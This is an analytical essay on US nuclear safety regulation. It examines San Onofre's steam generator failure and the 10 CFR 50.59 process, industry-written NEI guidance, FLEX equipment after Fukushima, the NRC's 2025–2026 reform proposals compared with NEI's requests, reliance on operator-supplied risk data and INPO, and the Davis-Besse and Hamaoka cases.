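On 31 January 2012 a tube in Unit 3 leaked. Eight tubes failed tests in March, according to the NRC (2012), and Edison found that more than 100 had worn by rubbing against each other. Edison estimated that the radioactive release gave a member of the public a dose of 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100. But the reactors never restarted, and in June 2013 Edison announced that it would close both permanently.

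Mitsubishi had made a design error. Conditions inside the steam generators were more severe than it had predicted, and the tubes vibrated against one another. The NRC (2013) found that Edison's staff had repeatedly questioned FIT-III, Mitsubishi's computer model of heat and water flow, but eventually accepted the design. Mitsubishi had also failed to rigorously evaluate all the concerns its outside experts raised about the model. The NRC cited Edison for failing to verify the design, a violation of the NRC's quality-assurance rules, not of 50.59.

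Edison had also handled 50.59 badly. The Inspector General reported that the replacement changed at least 14 methods of analysis that Edison's screening did not mention. Edison had treated a switch from one computer code to another as an adjustment to an existing method, although the NRC considered it a change to a different method. The NRC called the error a minor violation because it saw no reasonable likelihood that the change would have required approval.

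NRC inspectors had missed these problems. In 2009 an inspection team chose the Unit 2 steam generator package as one of 35 items to review and found nothing wrong with it. After the leak, another team examined the package but did not record whether Edison had needed an amendment. NRC officials later gave the Inspector General's investigators different answers. The leader of the post-leak team thought Edison had not needed an amendment, while the acting head of the NRC's reactor office said he could not tell because of gaps in the paperwork. A former deputy head of the regional office believed that Edison should have applied for one, and that the NRC would not have approved the design.

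In the NRC's own *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation Event*, three senior managers (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) concluded that neither the regulation nor NEI 96-07 had any bearing on the design error. Operators are supposed to verify a design before they apply 50.59, and nobody had recognised this error by then. The managers recommended more training for inspectors and clearer guidance, but no change to the regulation and no extra inspection hours.

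They were judging their own agency, but they were probably right about the cause of the leak. That does not settle whether the NRC should have reviewed the design. An application would have let the agency's specialists examine it before Edison installed the equipment, though they might have missed the error too. Edison's engineers doubted the model but still accepted its results.

San Onofre is therefore good evidence that one operator applied the process poorly and that inspectors failed to notice. It is much weaker evidence against NEI 96-07, which operators had used at many plants that did not suffer this kind of wear. But it shows a limit of the regulation itself that rewording the guidance would not remove. Operators use their own analysis to decide which changes need NRC approval, so an error they have not noticed will not prompt them to seek it.

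### Corrections to an endorsed text

The managers found one fault in NEI 96-07, in a sentence that Edison's evaluations had quoted. They said the fault had not caused the shortcomings in those evaluations and that correcting it would not have revealed the design error.

The sentence concerned methods of analysis. Under the regulation, an operator can adjust part of a method in its safety analysis report if the results are conservative or essentially the same. It can switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended application. NEI's sentence merged these two provisions. It allowed a revised method if the results were essentially the same as, or more conservative than, those of the previous revision or of another method the NRC had accepted. An operator could take this to mean that it should compare a new version with the last one, even if its safety analysis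 report still described an older one. Small differences might then add up to a large one that no single comparison would show.

The NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, Tests, and Experiments"* (2019), Revision 1 of Regulatory Guide 1.187, separated the two provisions again and clarified NEI's passage on accidents of a different type. NEI had explained that a break in a small pipe is not a new type of accident if the safety analysis report already covers a worse break in a larger pipe nearby. The two accidents in this example are related, but NEI's closing sentence mentioned only severity, so an operator might have dismissed an entirely new kind of accident because an unrelated one was worse. NRC staff said that the comparison does not apply if the report analyses no related event.

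The NRC had endorsed both passages in November 2000 and did not correct them until May 2019, more than four years after the managers' report. Its staff also softened their description of the problem, from "potentially misleading statements" in the draft, *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, Tests, and Experiments"* (2016), to "ambiguous" language in the final guide.

Seven people and organisations commented on the draft. Daniel Cronin objected that the staff were rewriting NEI's words, which he considered an inappropriate use of a regulatory guide. The staff agreed they should have made clear that they were only clarifying the text, and they dropped a replacement phrase he had called vague. All 14 of NEI's comments led to some change, but most asked for corrections and clearer wording, which were easier to grant. The NRC made no changes in response to requests for tighter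 requirements from Schaefer and two anonymous commenters, and it gave reasons for refusing them.

### Public access to the guidance

One anonymous commenter searched NEI's website and the NRC's public records for the approved version of NEI 96-07 and could not find it. The NRC replied that the document was in its records and added the reference number to the final guide. The original guide of 2000 had included that number, so the text was public all along, but a reader of the 2016 draft could easily have failed to find it.

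Appendix E was harder to obtain. NEI issued this user's guide to topics that often come up in applying 50.59 in October 2011, and did not ask the NRC to endorse it. The NRC noted in 2019 that its public records did not contain a copy. The appendix has no official standing, and NEI was free to keep it for its members. But operators may use it in everyday decisions, and a resident who wanted to check one of those decisions could not have obtained it from the NRC.

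### Digital equipment

Digital controls needed their own appendix because a single software error could disable several backup systems at once. According to NEI's *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*, industry experts and NRC staff worked on the wider problem in a joint group, and more than 50 public meetings took place over three years before the agency issued a first document on digital upgrades in 2018.

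NEI completed Appendix D that November. In *DG-1356*, a draft guide published in May 2019, NRC staff proposed to endorse it "with exceptions and clarifications". One exception concerned malfunctions with a different result. NEI had argued that a result could be different only if a safety analysis already covered the malfunction and so provided a result for comparison. On that reading, a malfunction that nobody had analysed could never trigger NRC review under this criterion. The staff said NEI's position was not adequate to meet the regulation.

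NEI submitted a revised appendix in May 2020. A subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards then met to hear NRC staff explain the revisions and why they now agreed with the text. *Guidance for Implementation of Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2020), the NRC notice announcing Revision 2 of the regulatory guide that July, states that the agency endorsed the new appendix with clarifications and no longer mentions exceptions. As with NEI 15-03, the industry had revised its text to meet the staff's objections before the final endorsement.

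Comments on Revision 2 soon revealed another problem. In June 2021 the NRC issued Revision 3, which added a clarification about NEI's examples of how to screen changes to the controls that people use. Some of these examples involved an increase in response time. This correction took about a year, much less time than the one prompted by San Onofre.

### The July 2026 proposal

The NRC proposed two changes to 50.59 in July 2026, as part of a much larger rule revision. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let an operator use a probabilistic risk assessment to show that an increase in accident frequency or in the likelihood of a malfunction is minimal. The operator would calculate how much the change raises the estimated frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radioactivity. The NRC would have to have accepted the risk model in an earlier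 application, and the operator would have to maintain safety margins and layers of protection. Operators could also keep using engineering judgement. The NRC's guidance on this option is in a draft Revision 4 of Regulatory Guide 1.187. The option does not cover the criteria on accident consequences, so NEI's dose test would still apply.

The other change concerns methods of analysis, the subject of the sentence Edison quoted. An operator could adopt a new method without NRC approval if it followed an NRC-approved programme for testing models and estimating their uncertainty. The NRC argues that the present rule discourages operators from replacing old methods with more accurate ones, because they may have to apply for an amendment each time. That argument is reasonable for routine improvements, but the agency would review how an operator tests its methods instead of reviewing every new method.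 It would therefore rely more on operators in the area where their expertise is hardest to separate from their interests. As a safeguard, the NRC would have to approve the testing programme separately for each method it covers.

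## When the industry's proposal comes before the rule

The NRC usually sets a requirement before NEI writes guidance on meeting it. Sometimes the industry acts first, and the agency then writes its requirement knowing what operators have offered to do and perhaps what they have already bought. After the Fukushima accident, American operators were ordering portable pumps and generators before the NRC told them to prepare for a long blackout. In July 2025 NEI published a list of changes it wanted in the NRC's regulations, a year before the agency proposed its main revision of reactor licensing.

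### Portable equipment after Fukushima

In the weeks after the accident, the NRC appointed a six-member task force, headed by Charles Miller, to review its regulations. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), the industry started a voluntary effort at about the same time. NEI led it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which operators review one another's practices, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund. Their proposal became known as FLEX, for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". Each plant would keep portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables where a flood or earthquake was unlikely to destroy them.

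| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 July 2011 | The NRC's task force reports, with 12 main recommendations |
| December 2011 | The industry presents FLEX to the NRC |
| February 2012 | The industry announces that companies have bought or ordered more than 300 major pieces of equipment |
| 12 March 2012 | The NRC issues Order EA-12-049, which requires every operator to prepare for a long loss of power |
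| August 2012 | NEI completes NEI 12-06, its guide to FLEX, and NRC staff endorse it on 29 August |
| January 2019 | The commissioners approve a permanent rule, 10 CFR 50.155, but split 3–2 over flood and earthquake hazards |
| 9 August 2019 | The NRC publishes the rule |

The industry did not invent the idea of portable equipment. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC required operators to prepare for explosions and fires that could destroy a large part of a plant, and operators bought portable pumps for that purpose. The task force wanted them to protect this equipment from natural hazards and to keep enough of it for every reactor on a site.

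Order EA-12-049 set out what an operator's strategies had to achieve, and the industry's guidance, NEI 12-06, explained how to design them. NRC staff endorsed that guidance, with clarifications, in an interim guidance document. They can issue interim guidance faster than a regulatory guide. Operators then had until the end of February 2013 to submit their plans.

### FLEX during a station blackout

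A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. In a station blackout, the plant's staff have to remove that heat without the main electric pumps. FLEX divides the work into three phases:

1. The staff first use installed equipment. At many plants a pump driven by steam supplies cooling water, while batteries power the valves and instruments. Switching off less important equipment makes the batteries last longer.
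2. They then connect the portable equipment stored at the plant. Generators recharge the batteries, and pumps supply water to the reactor or its steam generators and to the pool that holds spent fuel.
3. Finally, they bring in larger equipment from elsewhere. The industry set up centres in Memphis and Phoenix that can deliver it to any American plant within about 24 hours.

Moving from the first phase to the second is delicate at a boiling-water reactor, the type used at Fukushima Daiichi. Portable pumps can push water into the reactor only at low pressure, so the staff have to release steam first. This uses up water, and the fuel may overheat if the portable pumps do not replace that water in time. Releasing too much steam would also stop the steam-driven pump before the portable pumps were ready. The National Research Council describes revised guidelines from the reactors' owners, under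 which staff should lower the pressure to about 200 pounds per square inch in a long blackout, but stop if they would lose cooling they still need by going further. NEI 12-06 calls for "appropriate controls" on this step but leaves the details to each plant.

The Council's main concern was the batteries. At Fukushima Daiichi the operators lost battery power as well as alternating current, and with neither they had a few hours at most to prevent damage to the fuel. Neither the NRC's order nor FLEX specifically addressed protecting a plant's batteries. The basic FLEX plan for the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania assumed that the batteries would survive and that portable generators would only have to recharge them. NEI 12-06 required some ability to cool the reactor and read its instruments without batteries, but if a flood destroyed the batteries, the staff might not have time to connect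 replacements already on site.

The Council also pointed out that FLEX concentrated on preventing fuel damage. If prevention failed, radiation could keep workers away from the places where they had to connect hoses and cables, as it had hindered workers in Japan. The Council thought FLEX would be much better if it also aimed to limit fuel damage once it had begun. In 2014 operators were still implementing FLEX, and the Council thought it was too soon to judge its overall effectiveness.

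### The task force's other recommendations

The task force had proposed that a plant in a blackout should cope for at least eight hours at first and then keep its fuel cool for up to 72 hours, with outside help arranged to arrive before that time ran out. Order EA-12-049 kept the three stages but set no fixed times for them. Each operator would calculate how long its own batteries and water would last and show that the next stage could begin in time.

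The NRC treated the task force's other recommendations very differently from one another:

- It ordered operators to install reliable water-level instruments in their spent fuel pools, much as the task force had asked.
- It ordered stronger vents for boiling-water reactors with containments like those at Fukushima Daiichi. NRC staff recommended in 2012 that the vents also have filters to trap radioactive material. The commissioners did not require them, and in 2015 they ended work on a filtering rule.
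- It told every operator to recalculate the flood and earthquake hazards at its site by current methods. It did not adopt the task force's proposal that operators repeat this every ten years, and instead set up a process for its own staff to follow new information about natural hazards.
- NRC staff proposed to require severe accident guidelines, which tell a plant's staff what to do once fuel has begun to melt. In 2015 the commissioners decided to leave the guidelines voluntary.
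- The commissioners declined to create the new regulatory framework that the task force had put first on its list, which would have brought requirements for rare, extreme events into one consistent system.

The recalculated hazards caused the sharpest disagreement. At many sites the new figures were worse than those the plant's designers had used. The NRC staff's draft of the permanent rule required FLEX to work under the new conditions. In January 2019 three commissioners, Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright, removed that requirement. The final rule, 10 CFR 50.155, requires operators to give FLEX equipment reasonable protection against natural hazards as severe as those in the plant's original design basis. The majority preferred to decide plant by plant whether the new figures justified further action.

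Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns disagreed. Baran argued that the rule would let operators prepare for hazards that engineers had calculated decades earlier, when the science was much less advanced. Many operators had already checked their FLEX plans against the new figures, so the immediate difference was probably smaller than the dispute suggests. But a one-time check is a weaker safeguard than a continuing duty under a regulation.

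### Did the industry set the terms?

Under FLEX, most plants had portable equipment in place well before the NRC turned the task force's advice on blackouts into a permanent rule, which took just over eight years. A shared approach also let operators pay jointly for the two national centres. Portable equipment is also useful even when nobody has predicted exactly which installed pump or cable will fail.

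The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, and other critics objected that companies were choosing equipment before the NRC had decided what it had to do. Companies that had already bought equipment would have a reason to resist any requirement it could not meet, and the NRC might hesitate to make them start again. NEI 12-06 also allowed operators to buy ordinary commercial equipment, which does not have to meet the quality standards for a plant's permanent safety systems.

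The critics were partly right. The basic three-stage plan came from the NRC's own task force, but FLEX made portable equipment the standard way to carry it out, and may have helped persuade the agency to drop the fixed times. In March 2012 the NRC could still have demanded more installed generators or better-protected batteries, but operators would have had to replace a programme they had already begun.

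The decisions on filters, severe accident guidelines and recalculated hazards had a cause other than a lack of expertise at the NRC. In each case NRC staff had worked out a stricter requirement, and the commissioners rejected it. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the rejection would point to capture only if it was caused by industry pressure and not by the commissioners' own view of costs and benefits.

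### Executive Order 14300 and NEI's list

On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which directed the agency to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. Congress had already asked the NRC, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, to take account of the benefits of nuclear power and to modernise its reviews.

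The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) published *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), which covers everything from hearings to radiation limits, two months after the order. NEI wanted the NRC to finish the new regulations by November 2026 and to use exemptions and changes in enforcement policy until then. It was also open about wanting to supply the text of the regulations. In July 2024, it had sent the NRC a proposal for licensing small, standardised reactors in large numbers, with alternatives to existing practice in 35 areas. In the 2025 document, it said it would continue developing approaches "that will serve as the basis for new regulations".

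The NRC published its main proposal on reactor licensing on 1 July 2026. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, it combines 17 measures in 553 pages. The public had 45 days to comment, so a resident would have had to read about 12 pages a day to finish it in that time. The NRC estimated that the changes would save the industry and the agency $1.86 billion, or $802 million if it discounted future savings at 7% a year.

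The table compares six of NEI's requests with the proposal. The last column gives any specific instruction in the President's order, apart from its general demand for a revision.

| Subject | NEI, July 2025 | NRC proposal, July 2026 | Specific instruction in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design changes the NRC requires during construction | Allow them only if the benefit exceeds the cost, including the cost of delay | Stop using greater standardisation as a reason to change a certified design | Set "stringent thresholds" |
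| Accidents a reactor must withstand | Set numerical limits on how rare an event can be and still count | Define the categories of event in the regulations and put the thresholds in a draft guide | Set thresholds based on data where feasible |
| Length of licences and permits | Remove expiry dates | Renew operating licences for up to 40 years instead of 20, and remove the expiry date for early site permits | Reconsider the length of renewed licences |
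| Engineering codes | Remove the NRC's restrictions on code cases | Let operators request alternatives to more of the requirements | None |
| Quality assurance | Accept general standards such as ISO 9001 | Add a voluntary set of simpler criteria for applicants that meet certain conditions | None |
| Reactors near towns | Reduce or remove population limits for lower-risk designs | Keep the preference for thinly populated areas, with exceptions | None |

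Both NEI and the NRC cited the construction of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. NEI complained that the reactors had needed 215 licensing actions and more than 143,000 hours of NRC inspection, figures it took from the plant's operator. The NRC suggested in its proposal that some of the changes it had reviewed there "may not have been important to safety". NEI wanted to abolish Tier 2*, a protected category of design information, but Power Magazine reports that the NRC proposed to clarify the categories. The agency would also let builders depart from some of the most protected information without an exemption if they met specified criteria.

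Under NEI's proposed accident thresholds, the strictest design requirements would cover events expected at least once in 10,000 years at a given reactor. Operators would still plan for rarer events, down to about one in a million years, under less demanding rules. NEI hoped for 300 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity by 2050. If that meant 300 one-gigawatt reactors, an event slightly too rare at each reactor to fall under the strictest requirements would still happen somewhere in the fleet about once every 33 years, since 300 ÷ 10,000 is 0.03 a year. NEI also asked for a margin to allow for uncertainty. The NRC's version would make the thresholds guidance, so applicants could justify another approach.

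The agreement on licence terms is less significant than it looks. The NRC proposed to extend manufacturing licences, which let a company build many reactors of one design in a factory, from 15 years to 40. By NEI's own account, the commissioners had approved that change in November 2024, six months before the President's order. NEI wanted to remove expiry dates altogether, which for operating licences would require Congress to change the 40-year limit in the Atomic Energy Act. The NRC did propose that early site permits, which approve a location before a company applies to build there, would not expire. But time-sensitive findings, such as those on earthquakes and population, would no longer be final after 20 years unless the permit holder updated them.

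The industry's proposal and the NRC's differ most on engineering codes. NEI asked the NRC to remove its restrictions on code cases (approved variations on a code) and to adopt the standards committees' interpretations "without exceptions". That would have removed much of the agency's power to correct an outside text before making it binding. The NRC instead proposed to let operators request alternatives to any part of 10 CFR 50.55a. Operators would still need the agency's authorisation, and would have to show either that the alternative provided acceptable quality and safety or that following the rule would cause hardship without a compensating benefit.

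The NRC would allow a reactor in a more crowded area if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. NEI had wanted lower-risk reactors to qualify for looser population limits or none. On quality assurance, the agency accepted NEI's broader argument that nuclear suppliers could use methods from other industries, but it kept the existing criteria for applicants that did not qualify for the new ones or did not want to use them.

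NEI had also listed 10 CFR 50.59 among the regulations to revise, but explained little beyond saying that some minor changes still needed NRC approval. The NRC developed its proposed changes to the regulation in far more detail. NEI separately asked to abolish the reports that operators send the NRC on changes they make under 50.59, but this is not among the proposal's major provisions.

### What a match can prove

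NEI may have influenced the NRC, but the similarities alone don't prove it. NEI wrote its list after the President's order and organised much of it around the order's demands. One heading repeats the order's phrase "credible, realistic risks". Where the NRC and NEI both follow the order, they could agree without either having influenced the other.

The industry might also have had influence earlier, when the ADVANCE Act or the executive order was being written. NEI says it had been calling for major reform for more than a decade, and it sent the NRC comments on executive orders in February 2025, three months before the President signed this one. If the industry helped shape the law or the order, the NRC could be following NEI's preferences even while carrying out legitimate instructions from elected officials. Testing that would require the drafts and correspondence behind both documents.

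The last three subjects in the table are more revealing because the order gave no specific instruction on them. On all three, the NRC moved toward NEI's position but stopped well short of what NEI had requested. This suggests that the NRC was receptive to the industry's ideas but still made its own choices. It is weaker evidence about the earlier decision to loosen the rules at all, which the President had largely made for the NRC.

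In its list, NEI also asked the NRC to change how its staff track new information about natural hazards, a process the agency adopted after Fukushima in place of the ten-year reviews. NEI complained that the staff had reached conclusions without enough consultation, and said they should evaluate "only credible risks". Better data and more discussion could improve the process, but if the staff first have to show that a hazard is credible, they may be less likely to discover that an old estimate was wrong.

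### Rules the NRC has finished

By late November 2026 the NRC had not finalized the July proposal. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, had told reporters in July that he expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. On 1 July the agency had also proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", which NEI also wanted removed. According to Power Magazine, explicit numerical limits and multi-year caps would replace it.

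The NRC had, however, completed several narrower rules. One of them, Part 53, created a new way to license advanced reactors. The agency announced it in March 2026 as part of its work under the order (*NRC Unveils First New Reactor Licensing Process in Decades*, 2026), but Congress had required such a rule in a 2019 law. NEI had asked the NRC to reissue the draft rule and adopt the industry's recommendations.

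Another rule concerns reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has already authorised. NEI wanted the NRC to license these within six months and to review only the matters that the law reserves to it. Under the final rule of October 2026, an applicant can use results from the earlier authorisation as evidence of safety, but the NRC must still conduct its own review. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the agency received nearly 140 distinct comments. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, feared that applicants could bypass independent civilian oversight or meet lower standards. In response, the NRC added a passage confirming that its safety requirements had not changed.

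The NRC also gave NEI less than it requested on contested licensing hearings, in which members of the public can challenge an application. NEI wanted the agency's technical staff to decide these challenges while reviewing the application, and wanted to end the requirement that participants disclose relevant documents to each other. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, the final rule of 3 November 2026 reduces disclosure but does not end it, and sets deadlines for the presiding officers who decide the disputes. The NRC also dropped its own proposals to limit representation by non-lawyers and to make challengers argue their whole case before learning whether the agency would hear it. NEI had similarly wanted challengers to present their evidence at the start.

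The agency came much closer to NEI's position on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. NEI wanted the committee to examine only new technologies that matter for safety, and the order had told the NRC to cut the committee's work to the legal minimum. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* describes a rule published on 17 November 2026 that focuses the committee on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The committee would no longer review licence renewal applications or conduct its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research. It would also lose the right to recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days.

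The commissioners could still ask the committee to study a subject. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. But the committee is one of the few bodies outside the NRC's staff with the knowledge to question an industry method, and under the new rule it would have less power to start such an inquiry on its own. The NRC considered the rule uncontroversial and issued it without first asking for comments. It will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December 2026.

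## Safety data and risk models supplied by the operator

Guidance explains how an operator can show that its plant is safe, but the operator supplies most of the numbers needed. Its staff count the shutdowns, record when pumps fail and build the plant's risk model. The NRC checks a sample of this work through its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in April 2000. In March 2026 the commissioners voted to cut the core inspections in that process.

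### Performance indicators and inspection findings

The NRC judges plants in seven areas, including backup safety systems, emergency preparedness and the barriers that contain radioactivity. It bases its judgments on numbers that operators report and problems that its own inspectors find.

Operators calculate performance indicators and send them to the NRC every quarter. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) counted nearly 20 of them, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Operators report them voluntarily, according to the NRC's *Plant Summaries*, but an NRC regulation requires whatever they submit to be complete and accurate. To calculate the indicators, operators follow NEI 99-02, a document in which the trade association NEI defines each one and explains what to count. NRC staff accept the document and help settle disputed cases.

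Each indicator is green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern. Under the thresholds published by the NRC (2025), for example, the indicator for reactor coolant leakage turns white above 50% of the limit in the plant's licence and yellow above 100%. The indicator for emergency drills turns white if the operator scores below 90% and yellow below 70%. The public can learn only whether a security indicator is green.

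Inspectors' findings have the same four colors. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pointed out, a green indicator means that the plant is performing as expected, but a green finding means that inspectors caught the operator doing something wrong that had very low safety significance. The NRC uses a table called the action matrix to combine indicators and findings and place each reactor in one of five categories. Reactors in the first category receive only the baseline inspections that every plant gets, and those in the fifth must shut down.

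### How much the indicators still tell apart

Almost every indicator report is green. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) that 156 of more than 30,000 indicator reports (about 0.5%) from 2001 to 2005 fell outside the green band. Inspectors made more than 4,000 findings in the same years, and about 97% of them were green.

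Non-green indicators have since become even rarer. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations and most senior staff member, told the commissioners that the average number per year was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014 (King, 2026). If the earlier average was close to the 31 a year that GAO's count implies, only about four a year remain, among roughly 6,000 reports. All of the recent ones involved transients.

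The overall ratings are nearly as uniform. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in the best category for 2025 and the other five in the second. In 2019, when 94 of 98 reactors were in the best category, the Bulletin compared the agency to a teacher suspected of grade inflation.

A measure that gives nearly every plant the same mark cannot rank them. It could still be a good way to warn of problems, because a well-run fleet should seldom trigger a warning. Warnings have to come before the damage is done, though, and GAO concluded in 2006 that the process was not as good as it could be at detecting early signs of decline. NRC inspectors told GAO that a plant's performance often declined because managers had become complacent or because the plant failed to correct known problems, but the indicators mostly count what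 happens after such failings.

The NRC planned in 2025 to replace the indicators with a broader set, but King reported that his staff dropped the idea soon after starting. Industry representatives had told the staff that the NRC already had access to plant data it could use to plan inspections. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell called dropping the plan "a missed opportunity". According to the NRC's summary of a July 2025 meeting, industry representatives also questioned whether the agency still needed the indicator that tracks how reliably backup safety systems work, citing its good historical results and the effort of maintaining it. That indicator is one of the few that could reveal worn equipment before it is needed in an accident, although operators calculate it partly from their own risk models.

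### Two risk models of the same plant

An operator's probabilistic risk assessment starts with events that could disrupt the plant, such as a broken pipe or a loss of grid power. For each event, analysts work out which safety systems would have to fail for the core to be damaged. They estimate how often the event happens and how likely those failures are, multiply the two, and add up the results for all the events. The total is the plant's core damage frequency, usually at most a few in 100,000 per year.

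Operators use these models to schedule maintenance, support requests for licence changes and argue about how serious an inspection finding is. The operator usually keeps the full model and sends the NRC results and a description. The agency relies heavily on industry peer reviewers to check the model against the consensus standard.

For its own calculations the NRC has a separate set of models, called SPAR (for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk), which Idaho National Laboratory maintains. They cover every operating plant. NRC analysts use them to judge how close an event came to causing an accident and to grade inspection findings by the risk that the problem added:

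| Colour of finding | Added core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million |
| White | 1 to 10 in a million |
| Yellow | 10 to 100 in a million |
| Red | More than 100 in a million |

Suppose poor maintenance leaves a backup pump unusable for 30 days. In this invented example, the model might give a core damage frequency of 20 in a million per year with the pump and 100 in a million per year without it. The added risk is (100 − 20) × 30/365, or about 6.6 in a million, so the finding is white. The operator may reply that its staff would have got the pump working in time nine times out of ten. If the NRC accepts that, the added risk falls to about 0.7 in a million and the finding is green. The operator knows best whether its staff could have done it, but it has the most to gain from a green finding.

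The NRC can use its SPAR models to question such claims. Its analysts can rerun a case with a more pessimistic assumption, or find that an operator's model leaves out a way for two pumps to fail together. But to make the models match the plant, the analysts depend on the operator's drawings, procedures and engineering calculations. They also compare their results with the operator's and investigate large differences. Many of the failure rates come from an industry-run database to which operators report equipment failures. Pooling data from the whole fleet limits the effect of one operator's poor records, but it does not correct for kinds of failure that operators everywhere overlook or do not report.

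A second model can therefore expose a mistake in an operator's reasoning much more easily than a false or missing fact. The NRC needs inspectors to check the facts, partly because operators don't always report them. *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown*, a Brookings commentary published after Fukushima, says that the NRC's inspector general had found 24 instances in which plants failed to report equipment defects that could pose safety risks, and that the agency had not penalised an operator for such a failure in eight years.

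### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The industry also inspects itself. Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other companies visits each plant to watch people at work and compare the plant with the best in the industry. INPO then grades the plant. Chief executives see how their plants compare with their competitors', and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

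These teams probably understand daily life in a control room better than most government inspectors, and they can criticise management habits that break no rule. But INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, and although NRC staff can read them, the agency does not publish them. When a campaign group sued for INPO reports held by the NRC, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold information that a company had provided voluntarily and would not normally release. INPO argues that people speak more freely if their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This is a good argument, but residents cannot find out how INPO graded their local plant.

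The NRC relies directly on INPO in regulating training. Its regulations require operators to train technicians, maintenance staff and control-room operators through programmes based on an analysis of each job. Operators can meet that requirement through accreditation by a board that INPO supports, and the NRC monitors the accreditation process instead of approving each programme itself. It still examines and licenses control-room operators individually.

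Crowell wrote in March 2026 that the industry's assessments complement NRC oversight and should not replace it. In *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*, fellow commissioner Matthew Marzano (2026) broadly agreed but noted that the inspection cuts would mean "greater reliance on licensees to identify and correct deficiencies". He therefore wanted the NRC to review its cooperation agreement with INPO, and the commissioners ordered a review to follow an assessment due in December 2028.

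### Davis-Besse

In early 2001 an operator in South Carolina found cracks in the metal tubes, called nozzles, through which control rods enter the top of a reactor vessel. A badly cracked nozzle could break off and let cooling water pour out. In August the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors what they knew about their nozzles, and wanted the plants most likely to have cracked nozzles to inspect them by the end of the year.

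One of these was Davis-Besse in Ohio, whose operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling outage planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down earlier. FirstEnergy responded with accounts of its past inspections and its own estimates of the risk, and offered to shut the plant down on 16 February. The NRC accepted that date and never issued the order.

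The water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which can eat through ordinary steel if it leaks and collects. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found that the acid had eaten a cavity in the vessel head, which GAO describes as the size of a pineapple. The acid had gone through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the water. The plant did not restart for two years.

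FirstEnergy had told the NRC that earlier inspections showed no leaking nozzles, without making clear that boric acid deposits had hidden parts of the vessel head. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million in a settlement with federal prosecutors and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

The false statements do not excuse the NRC entirely. Its inspector general concluded that the staff had agreed to the later date largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and had in effect demanded proof of a safety problem before acting. Rust and boric acid also kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors in the reactor building. The NRC's inspectors on site knew that workers were changing the filters unusually often, but nobody recognised where the rust was coming from.

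The delay also mattered less than the years of undetected corrosion before it. FirstEnergy inspected about seven weeks after the NRC's original deadline, but the acid had probably been eating the steel for several years. At a U.S. House hearing, a member of Congress recalled that the NRC had rated Davis-Besse green in every aspect of its performance until the damage was discovered. Risk models didn't reveal the damage either, because analysts were calculating the danger from cracked nozzles and didn't know about the hole in the vessel head.

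Afterwards the NRC changed its inspections and began to focus more on safety culture, meaning whether an organisation gives safety problems the attention they deserve. GAO reported that some in the industry opposed this as too subjective. The objection has some merit, since inspectors may disagree about whether a management team is complacent, but the objective measures at Davis-Besse had been green.

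### Hamaoka

Japan's Hamaoka plant is on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in an area exposed to very large earthquakes from the Nankai Trough. Its operator, Chubu Electric, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which Japan created after Fukushima, first had to agree on the strongest shaking the reactors must withstand.

Engineers estimate this by simulating earthquakes. The same fault can produce many patterns of shaking, so they generate a set of seismic waves and select one to represent them. Chubu explained to the NRA how it made that selection, but it actually used a different method. According to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits N-Plant Data Fraud Report* (2026), the company said it had used undisclosed methods since at least 2018 and had deliberately chosen waves other than the average ones. The choice may have made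 the earthquake hazard look smaller than it was.

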